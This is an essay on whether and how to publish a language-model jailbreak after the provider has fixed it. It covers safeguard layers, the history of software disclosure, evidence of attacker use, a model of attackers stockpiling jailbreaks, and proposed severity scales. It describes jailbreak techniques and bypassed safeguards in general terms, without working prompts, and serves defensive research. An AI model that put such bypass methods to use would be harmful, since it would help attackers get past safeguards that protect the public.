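# Publishing a language-model jailbreak after the provider has fixed it: timing, permission and content

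## What a jailbreak is, what fixing one means, and where disclosure rules come from

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own servers and train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting such a model that makes it produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Academics, security professionals and hobbyists keep finding new jailbreaks, and many want to publish them in a paper, preprint or blog post. The usual advice, which comes from software security, is to tell the provider (the company that runs the model and can change its safeguards), give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. Software makers and researchers argued for about two decades before they settled on this custom, and it relies on facts about software that are only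 partly true of language models.

### Safeguards, and how much of them a jailbreak defeats

Xander Davies leads the safeguards team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In a talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, he defined safeguards roughly as the technical controls providers use to reduce the risk of attacks specific to AI. Safeguards come in layers, and Anthropic lists four for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026: access controls, which limit who can use a capability; safety training, which teaches the model to refuse; classifiers, separate AI systems that check prompts or answers and block dangerous ones; and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after the fact. These safeguards do not cover all unwanted behaviour. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions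 the company gives it, and publishes those prompts itself.

Jailbreaks vary in how many kinds of forbidden requests they work on. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines a jailbreak as universal when the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow one works for only one or a few. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, uses a more practical test. The technique must get a user through a whole harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, so a single toxic remark would not count. A technique that unlocks everything in one branch of hacking and nothing elsewhere would pass Davies's test but perhaps only half meet the CNAS definition.

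Calling something a jailbreak can have serious consequences. Within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic described a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only verbal evidence. The government, relying on what it called a highly credible partner, issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS wrote that the severity of the jailbreak was unresolved.

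Providers have made jailbreaking harder but have not ended it. According to Computer Weekly, AISI could get around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In January 2026, testers attacked an Anthropic defence for more than 1,700 hours and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Three months later, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to CNAS, jailbreaks remain possible because a model learns from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing, so the line is always approximate.

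### What counts as a fix

A fix, or remediation, is any change by the provider that makes a reported jailbreak fail, wholly or mostly. Providers can do this in quite different ways.

The provider can leave the model unchanged and retrain a classifier, or add a new one, to recognise the reported technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. One of the two heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. But the model would still answer the prompt, so a variant that the classifier misses works as well as before. Broader blocking also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block out of caution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than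 for earlier models and accepted more false alarms.

Further refusal training changes the model itself, so protection no longer depends on a filter alone. But the model is still trained on examples, and prompts that only loosely resemble the reported one may still get through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's position that fixing these problems requires long-term effort across disciplines, but they disagree with it. Under Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, raters may give a higher score to cases with no near-term fix, where the technique exploits a fundamental capability of the model.

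Providers also ban accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans. A ban stops one user but leaves the technique working for everyone else, so a ban alone is not a fix in the sense above, although a provider might mention it when a finder asks what has happened since the report.

The provider can also withdraw the feature that the jailbreak depends on, put it behind an identity check, or take the whole model down. A withdrawal stops the jailbreak more reliably than any retraining while it lasts, but every legitimate user loses access too. The weakness returns with the feature unless the provider has changed something else. Fable 5 came back in July 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would open a channel for outside researchers to submit further cyber jailbreaks in it,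 which suggests that the company did not consider the problem solved.

Providers often combine these measures. After AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A finder who hears that a jailbreak is "fixed" has good reason to ask which of these the provider means.

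### From secrecy to the 90-day deadline

Veterans quoted in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* recall that before the late 1980s, people who knew of security holes in software mostly traded them in secret. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program released by a Cornell student, infected several thousand computers. According to Palella's *Vulnerability Disclosure, The Double Edged Sword*, the attack led to the creation of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) that same year. CERT/CC takes in reports of flaws and passes them to the companies concerned. Meanwhile, experts talked on closed mailing lists. On one list, Zardoz, cautious members only hinted at new bugs while others complained that hints were useless, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*.

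Bugtraq, an open mailing list, began in 1993, reportedly because people thought CERT/CC was doing its job badly. Many people who posted there believed in full disclosure, which meant publishing all details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), the argument for it is that public pressure makes vendors act faster and that users deserve to know what threatens them. The drawback is that attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists.

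In October 2000, CERT/CC itself moved towards openness by announcing that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, but never with working attack code (CERT/CC, 2000). It would shorten the period if attackers were already using the flaw and lengthen it if the fix required changing a standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC adopted the policy partly because it had found that researchers who saw no orderly way to publish tended to do so on their own to force the vendor to act.

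A year later, after a run of destructive worms, a manager at Microsoft's security centre attacked the practice of publishing exploit instructions. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that the worms used the published techniques, in some cases down to the file names and code. He argued that administrators need to know that a patch exists but don't need to know how the attack works. His own evidence complicates this argument, because vendors had released patches for those flaws up to a year before the worms struck and few users had installed them. Researchers also had grievances against vendors. In 2005, Cisco had a speaker's slides cut out of the printed materials of a security conference and took legal action against him.

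The quarrel led to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the provider first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The embargo is the time in between, when both keep the finding private. Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated disclosure" in 2010 to replace "responsible disclosure", which CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* also rejects as too vague. The new name did not settle who decides when the embargo ends. Google's researchers had left that decision to the vendor for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team that looks for security flaws, describes the results as poor, with many fixes taking more than six months and some never arriving.

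Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014, popularised a fixed deadline. The vendor gets 90 days, after which the team publishes whether or not a patch is out. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. A vendor within two weeks of finishing a patch can get a short extension. By its own count in July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5 per cent of cases. We can't tell from that figure what the same vendors would have done without a deadline, but the comparison with the earlier decade suggests that deadlines may have helped. One vendor's response time also fell by 40 per cent over seven years.

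The 90-day deadline remains a custom with many exceptions. CERT/CC keeps its 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and reports them, cut its own period from 180 days to 120. Microsoft objected at the time that faster is not always better, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. By 2026 there was pressure to shorten deadlines instead. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* quotes a security researcher who argues that AI has undone the assumptions behind the 90 days, including the assumption that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. Project Zero still applies its 90-day deadline, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* treats 90 days as the industry standard for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's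 software.

### Where a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

AI companies adopted the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure early, but with reservations. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* cites it as the example to follow but acknowledges that nobody yet knows the best practice for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a joint post by AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also supported applying it to AI. The post listed open questions about how to mitigate weaknesses in safeguards, handle attacks that work on several models, and judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. Another view is that the mechanism hardly matters. On this view, a command that leaks confidential data is a vulnerability whether it tricked a database or a language model. This is more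 useful for leaks than for jailbreaks, where no data need escape and the harm lies in what the model tells the person who asked.

Willis (2025) of Project Zero observes that a phone's owner still has a flaw after the maker releases a patch, until the owner installs the update. The extra 30 days exist for that reason. A provider changes a hosted model on its own servers, so users have nothing to install and a finder can reasonably publish sooner after the fix. OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to Burges Salmon, though those were partly flaws of the conventional kind. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a cloud service which updates continuously could commit to 30 days in all. But Project Zero publishes quickly partly because attackers work out the details from the patch anyway. That reason is weaker for a hosted model, because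 outsiders have no patch to examine and an attacker may learn of the technique only from the paper.

Conventional programs follow instructions that people wrote, and a good patch removes the faulty one. Language models run on probabilistic rules learned from data. Because of this difference, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) lists whether anyone can "patch" a model at all as an open question. The same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a fix may lower its success rate without bringing it to zero. A single failed retry after the provider's announcement therefore proves little, and the finder should wait for a proper test. But if CNAS is right that the line between answering and refusing always stays approximate, a finder who waited for a perfect fix would never publish, which is a reason to agree on an end date at the start.

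A technique that works on one company's model often works on another's. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that software has the same problem. In 2008, as Duo recounts, Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the internet's domain name system and worked in secret with the affected vendors until they released their patches on the same day. AI mostly lacks the habit of passing reports on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the organisations receiving reports do not share them by default, so the finder has to write to every affected company. According to *FMF Information-Sharing*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about jailbreaks, among other things. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the arrangement. This all favours waiting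 to publish a jailbreak, because the first provider's fix does not protect other providers' users.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download their parameters, and the maker cannot change those copies afterwards. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch. Any harm from publishing a jailbreak for these models is therefore lasting, and delaying publication helps little because there is no fix to wait for. The content of the publication then matters more than its timing.

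The last difference is in public records. Since 1999, software flaws have been eligible for a number in the CVE system, where anyone can look them up, and CERT/CC or the vendor usually issues an advisory. Jailbreaks usually get neither, and many companies have no process for reporting them. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for flaws defined by traditional security goals. Without an advisory, the finder's article may be the only public evidence that the jailbreak existed and that the provider dealt with it, which is a strong reason to publish something. The lack of an advisory also makes the disclosure statement more important. This is the passage that records whom the finder told, when, and what the text leaves out.

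### Timing, permission and content in an invented case

Suppose a doctoral student joins a company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and signs a non-disclosure agreement that forbids her to reveal her findings without the company's consent. She finds that one style of prompting gets the company's chatbot to give detailed help with several kinds of computer break-in. She reports the jailbreak in March, and in April the company writes that a retrained classifier now blocks it. She then tries it twenty times, and it works once. The technique also works on a rival's model, and the rival has not answered her email. Her draft paper contains the prompts, the chatbot's answers and a table of success rates.

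The timing depends on whether a jailbreak that still works one time in twenty counts as fixed, and on how long the researcher should have to wait for a rival provider that has not replied. She also needs the company's permission, because the repair does not release her from her contract, and the company may refuse consent even when the danger is over. Its consent would not make the rival's users any safer. As for content, other researchers could probably learn most of what they need from the success rates and a general account of the weakness, while the working prompts would be most useful to someone who wants to attack the rival's model.

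## Whether publishing a fixed jailbreak does more good than harm

Once a provider has fixed a reported jailbreak, the finder has done most of what she can for that model's users. Publishing does more good only if others learn from it, such as rival providers, researchers who build defences, or officials who judge how safe these systems are. Attackers may learn from it too. How much each side gains varies widely between jailbreaks, and hardly anyone has measured it. The case for publishing looks strongest when the finding exposes a kind of weakness that nobody had described, and weakest when it is a variation on a known trick.

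### What other people learn

Jailbreaks carry over between companies' models partly because the leading providers build their safeguards with the same basic techniques. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, describes how Italian researchers got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by changing the style of their requests. A provider that reads about such a method can test its own model the same day.

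Private warnings to each company can't always replace a paper, because some companies don't answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A paper also reaches people the finder would not think to email, such as academics who work on defences. But attackers can read it just as soon, so publishing is a poor substitute for a private warning where one would work.

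Others learn more from a published jailbreak when the flaw is an example of a wider problem. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, recounts finding about a hundred security holes in websites in the early 2010s. He reported them but mostly did not publish them, because others would have learned nothing from one more hole of a familiar kind. Later he found that over half of the Chrome browser extensions he studied were open to attack. He let the developers fix the specific flaws and then published, because those fixes would not stop other developers from making the same mistakes. Many jailbreaks resemble these extension flaws, in that the provider blocks the reported technique but the underlying weakness probably remains in other models trained in the same way.

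Published jailbreaks also let outsiders check what companies claim. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that Claude's protections come in many layers and that getting past one does not mean getting past the others. Outsiders can best judge that claim if people who got past several layers report what happened. Providers have little reason to publish such reports themselves, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A fixed jailbreak describes a system that no longer exists, but the account still shows how well the safeguards held while the company was vouching for them. A series of such accounts would show whether the safeguards are improving.

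Officials also need details, and publishing them can correct an exaggerated fear. The US government restricted Fable 5 because of a finding that the public could not read. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, later described the finding in an account quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The researchers had given the model code that contained known or planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked, and the researchers then turned the results by hand into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris thought it absurd to call this a dangerous jailbreak, because fixing bugs is what coding models are for. Others may disagree, but they could not debate the question until they knew what the researchers had done.

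### Whether publicity makes companies act faster

The usual evidence that publicity pressures companies comes from software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. They estimated that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If that chance stayed constant, a patch that would otherwise take 50 days on average would take about 20. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster.

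In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger analysed the group's public data and found that publicly disclosed flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. He suspected that this simple comparison was misleading because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. He therefore fitted a statistical model to 2,242 records, controlling for severity, year and type of vendor. He concluded that patches took 35 per cent longer after private disclosure, and later revised this to 63 per cent.

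He admitted that the model fitted poorly, and his printed results seem to support the opposite of his conclusion. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that patches come sooner, and the averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive. His post therefore doesn't confirm the estimate by Arora and colleagues, though it is a useful warning about how finders choose which flaws to make public.

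Even if that estimate is right, it supports the case for publishing a fixed jailbreak only indirectly. The software vendors were under pressure because the public knew about a flaw that was still open. Publishing a jailbreak after the provider has fixed it cannot speed up that fix, but it can lead the provider to expect that future reports will become public too, which is a reason to handle them well.

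Providers may also resist pressure to fix a jailbreak when the fix would drive away legitimate users. LayerX, a security firm, told Anthropic that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. The Spokesman-Review reported that the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped criminals but also kept companies from testing their own networks.

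### Why publication may help attackers more than it does in software

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from software security, such as that attackers would build an equivalent anyway and that defenders need to study the model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when those arguments hold. They observe that the arguments fit software flaws unusually well, because vendors can usually patch a flaw quickly and completely, and attackers have a fair chance of finding it themselves.

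Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy he knew of was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI often resembles the locks more than the software. People misuse AI by exploiting ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In their example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice and can't easily stop doing so. The two researchers tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave aside other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

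Their argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. It concerns research that helps people build AI systems, whereas a jailbreak gets past safeguards that a company controls and can change in one place. But if those safeguards fail, the harm falls on society, where defences are slow and costly, so a good fix matters more than it would for a flaw that exposes only the company's own data.

The table applies their factors to the student in the invented case, whose technique still works one time in twenty on the fixed model and also works on a rival provider's model.

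| Factor | The student's jailbreak | Effect on the case for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Probably, because it is a style of prompting that needs no special equipment | Strengthens it |
| Do attackers share what they find? | Many do, so a working prompt would spread quickly | Weakens it if the paper prints the prompts |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Almost none with the exact prompts, more with a general description | Depends on what she prints |
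| Would defenders learn something new? | The first provider would not, but the rival and outside researchers might | Strengthens it |
| Does a good defence exist? | The retrained classifier blocks most attempts, but the model itself is unchanged | Weakens it somewhat |
| Can the defence reach everyone? | Each provider can update its own hosted model, but nobody can update downloaded copies of open-weight models | Depends on which models it affects |

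Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most those attackers who can use a technique but could not have discovered it, a group in what they call the "Goldilocks zone". Highly skilled attackers gain little because they would find the technique anyway, and the least skilled may not manage to use it. Printing exact prompts also helps people with hardly any skill, while a general account mostly helps people who were already close to finding the jailbreak. An author can therefore change the balance of good and harm by choosing how much detail to print, and still publish the paper.

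Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else will publish the same thing soon, or that one more paper adds little to what is already public. Even if this is true of each paper, researchers as a group can still give attackers a large collection of jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a researcher instead ask which decision she would want every researcher in her position to make.

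Attackers can combine jailbreaks, so one that no longer works alone may still be useful alongside others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The same search apparently did not produce that many for the other two models, so providers can evidently defend against much of what researchers have published if they make the effort. Not all of them do, and old techniques sometimes work again on a new model.

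Carlini argues that keeping some flaws quiet is pointless because nobody can really fix them. As early as he could, he published an attack on Glaze, a tool that alters artists' images so that AI companies can't usefully train on them. Artists who had already posted images could not protect them again, but others could stop relying on the tool. Victims of a jailbreak mostly have no such choice, because they are not the people using the chatbot. They are like the students in another of Carlini's cases. As a first-year student, he found a hole in his university's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' enrolments. The people who had built the system had left and the students could not stop using it, so he kept quiet for four years.

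### What attackers have used so far

The worry about publication is harder to judge because no public study appears to have traced jailbreaks from papers to real attacks, or compared misuse before and after a paper came out. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from companies and journalists who were asking other questions.

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described the jailbreak attempts seen against Gemini, Google's model, as basic and drawn from publicly available prompts. There were only a "handful", according to Computer Weekly. In one case, a hacking group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added requests for code. Gemini wrote a simple data-conversion script, then refused a follow-up request. So attackers do copy public prompts, but these cases suggest that they got little from them. Google could count only the attempts it noticed, and successful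 jailbreaks are harder to notice than clumsy ones. The prompts may also have come from forums and social media, so these cases don't show that attackers were reading research papers.

By 2026 Google was reporting far more ambitious misuse of AI, but the jailbreaks had not become much more sophisticated. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers linked to China who got help from Gemini by giving it a false professional role, which the company calls a simple technique. Attackers don't need a research paper to do this. The report also describes attackers who automate account creation to get anonymous access to the best models, so many attackers seem to put effort into access as well as prompts.

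Users of criminal forums show plenty of interest in jailbreaks. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) cites an analysis of 160 forum threads in which users mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream AI tools and had very little success with custom-made criminal ones. It reports similar findings of its own and notes that the highly complex hardware attacks academics have demonstrated hardly ever appear in real crime. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, criminals will ignore most technically demanding papers and use the ones that contain text to copy.

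Terrorist groups have their own ways of learning jailbreaks. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge, whose study ASIS International summarises, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They reported using jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and several accounts to get around safeguards, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The study is based on 57 interviews with 27 people. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* says that Islamic State has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that extremists also exchange prompts and chatbot conversations on Telegram.

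These groups may therefore not need academic papers, which weakens the case against publishing. But a member who reads a paper can use the group's channels to pass a working prompt to everyone else. The groups' trainers could be drawing on papers, forums or their own experiments, and it is hard to tell which from the interviews.

Observed attackers may also be a misleading sample, because some people keep new jailbreaks to themselves so that providers won't block them. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, uses a small mathematical model to work out when this makes sense. An attacker with a working jailbreak can use it now or wait for a more capable model. Suppose its chance of still working halves every *h* months, and its value grows by its original amount every *d* months as models improve. Waiting *t* months then has an expected value, relative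 to using it today, of

2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/d).

The first factor falls with time and the second rises. Their product is greatest at *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *d*, or at zero if that number is negative. The post takes *d* to be about 4.3 months, based on the testing organisation METR's measurements of how fast AI capabilities double. If the half-life *h* is 12 months, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months. If it is 3 months, there is almost no reason to wait.

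The model contains no data on real attackers, and its author acknowledges that the value of misuse may not grow linearly. Still, it is a reason not to be reassured by the clumsy attempts that Google saw. It also suggests a benefit of disclosure, since a technique becomes worthless to anyone saving it once providers learn about it and block it. Private reports can achieve this too, so publishing adds to the benefit only when it reaches providers that the finder could not warn. Until those providers act, everyone else who learns the technique can use it against their models.

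### A decision to publish in full, and a plea to write fewer papers

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published an automated attack on several well-known chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and explained why they were disclosing it in full. They acknowledged that their work could help people generate harmful content, but reasoned that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. Manual jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they judged the additional harm to be small "for the time being". They expected the risks to grow as companies gave language models more power to act on their own, and they wanted people to understand the danger before that happened. They told the companies that ran the large closed models before publishing.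 They expected the printed examples to stop working, but did not claim that anyone could solve the underlying problem.

This is still a useful model of how to reason about publication, because readers can check each step. Shevlane and Dafoe would object to one step, because they would not let an author count the existing literature in her favour. Their framework fits better with the claim that a dedicated team would find the attack, though that claim does not cover less capable people who would not have found it.

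The judgement that the additional harm was small is also dated. Zou and colleagues applied it only to their own time, when a jailbroken chatbot could do much less damage. By 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave thought that jailbroken models might already be able to help someone use chemical or biological weapons. An author today would have to make the argument again for the models her technique works on.

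*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando's essay for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, makes the best-known case against writing more of these papers. His main objection is that most of them teach us almost nothing, rather than that they are dangerous. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small improvements in accuracy. A typical paper makes a small change to a known jailbreak and reports a success rate a few percentage points higher.

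Rando notes that after the first famous paper on buffer overflows, a common memory flaw, the important work by software researchers introduced new kinds of exploitation or new defences. They did not write hundreds of papers with further examples. He wants jailbreak researchers to look for unknown weaknesses too, and to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. He sees particularly little value in showing that a small change to an attack gets past a provider's latest patch, since everyone already knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

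Rando later discussed several objections from colleagues. One was that authors are poor judges of their own work, so reviewers should share responsibility for deciding what matters. He thought this a good point but still believed that researchers benefit from questioning themselves first. Others said that even small contributions bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, though he would rather see those people work on more promising problems. Another objection was that models really are becoming more robust. He replied that most of the progress comes from closed systems with many components, which outsiders find hard to evaluate, and that people have still broken all of them in some way.

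Rando disagrees with Zou and colleagues less than his essay's title suggests. He counts their 2023 attack among the important ones because it revealed a new way to exploit models at scale. He adds that researchers still test defences with the original attack rather than its slightly improved successors. This is a lasting benefit of publishing in full that most later papers don't offer.

His argument is also about what deserves a place at a major conference, and someone who finds a jailbreak can publish elsewhere. A familiar kind of jailbreak may not justify a paper, but a short post can record that it worked on a particular model, when the provider learned of it and whether the fix held. That record has some value even if the technique has no scientific value, and the post doesn't need to include working prompts.

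Before going on, an author should be able to answer these questions:

- Does the finding show a kind of weakness that people did not know about? If it is a variation on a known technique, would a short notice do as well as a paper?
- Who, apart from the provider that fixed it, would do something useful with the information? Could a private message reach them?
- Does the jailbreak still work anywhere, including on the fixed model after repeated attempts, on other companies' models, on open-weight models or on a newer release?
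- Who could use it after reading the paper but could not have found it alone, and how much damage could they do with it?
- Would most of the benefit survive if the paper left out the working prompts?
- Would the author be content if everyone with a similar finding published the same amount of detail?

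## How to judge whether a finding needs advance notice

An author who still wants to publish must decide whether to tell the provider first and, if so, whether to wait for it to act. Both decisions depend on how dangerous the jailbreak is. Software security has a standard scale, CVSS, that rates the danger of each flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines two decades of such systems for lessons that apply to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks had no shared scale in June 2026, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about the finding that took Fable 5 offline. By November, CNAS, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum had each proposed one. The three proposals agree on most of the important points but would sometimes rank the same finding quite differently.

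### Anthropic's four axes

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back online, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines its level: Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

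Before scoring a finding, a finder can check whether the model did something the provider wanted to prevent. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which is also part of security testers' work. It allows many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, though a large share fall within its safety margin. It aims to let benign requests through, such as fixing a known bug. Someone who gets past a block on a low-risk request has technically beaten a safeguard, but Anthropic does not consider such requests highly concerning.

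The most important axis is capability gain, or uplift, which measures how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, including other public models. The top score, 4, is for specialist-level output, or output that greatly speeds up specialists, where misuse would have severe consequences. Help useful only to novices scores lower. So does output that is often wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is Informational.

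Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Breadth matters partly because many attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help an attacker complete all of them.

To score ease of weaponisation, raters assume the attacker already has the recipe and judge how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could therefore greatly help expert hackers but score low on ease of weaponisation because only a very experienced prompter can reproduce it.

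The last axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), raters consider whether the technique is already public, whether a testing team could find it with standard effort, or whether it takes specialist work and the finder has reported it confidentially. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

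Raters may raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it because a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is alarming enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The rule stops a provider from lowering a level it dislikes after scoring, but the provider can still choose low scores to begin with.

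Mitchell reports that, in Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, the top of the scale, and a harmless database-attack example like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0, the bottom.

Another example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds it today provides no gain, because every scanner already detects it, so scoring stops there and the finding is CJS-0.

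A severity score needs a date, because a jailbreak that deserved a warning in March may give attackers nothing new by the time a conference accepts the paper. Once a provider has completely fixed a jailbreak, it no longer helps attackers against that provider's model, though it may still help them a lot against a rival's.

### Scoring the student's jailbreak

In the invented case, a student's style of prompting gets a chatbot to help with several kinds of computer break-in. Suppose two security professionals read the chatbot's answers before the fix. They find them correct and quicker to use than a web search, but think an expert would learn little. The capability gain is above zero but well below 4. Breadth is fairly high, because the technique works for several kinds of break-in. Ease of weaponisation is also high, because an attacker only has to rephrase a request.

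Discoverability is harder to score because two parts of Anthropic's definition conflict here. The student has kept the technique confidential, which suggests zero. But it needs no special equipment, so other people might find it easily, which suggests the full score. The time she took to find it is some evidence of how easily others could. If she found it in an afternoon, keeping it confidential protects very little. Suppose it took her two months and the rater accepts a zero.

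Call her scores on the other three axes *g*, *b* and *w*. While she keeps quiet, the sum is *g* + *b* + *w*. If she prints the working prompts, discoverability goes from zero to its maximum, *d*, and the sum becomes

*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*.

Publication gives the chatbot no new capabilities, but it may have raised the jailbreak by a whole level. A general description without prompts would probably raise the score by less. If the capability gain, *g*, is zero, the calculated level stays at CJS-0 even after publication, which is a good reason to settle *g* before arguing about anything else.

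This axis gives a discreet finder a lower score than a careless one with the same technique, so a provider that deals with the highest scores first may leave the discreet finder's report until later. She could ask the provider for two scores, one for now and one for the day after she publishes. The second is more useful for deciding whether to wait.

### Two other frameworks and where they disagree

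In June 2026, CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use in assessing jailbreaks. Universality is how widely the jailbreak works, from a single prompt to many prompts in one field to many prompts across several fields. Depth is whether it lasts for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself. "Unlocks" refers to how dangerous the resulting content is. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, and it is highest when someone has published the prompt itself.

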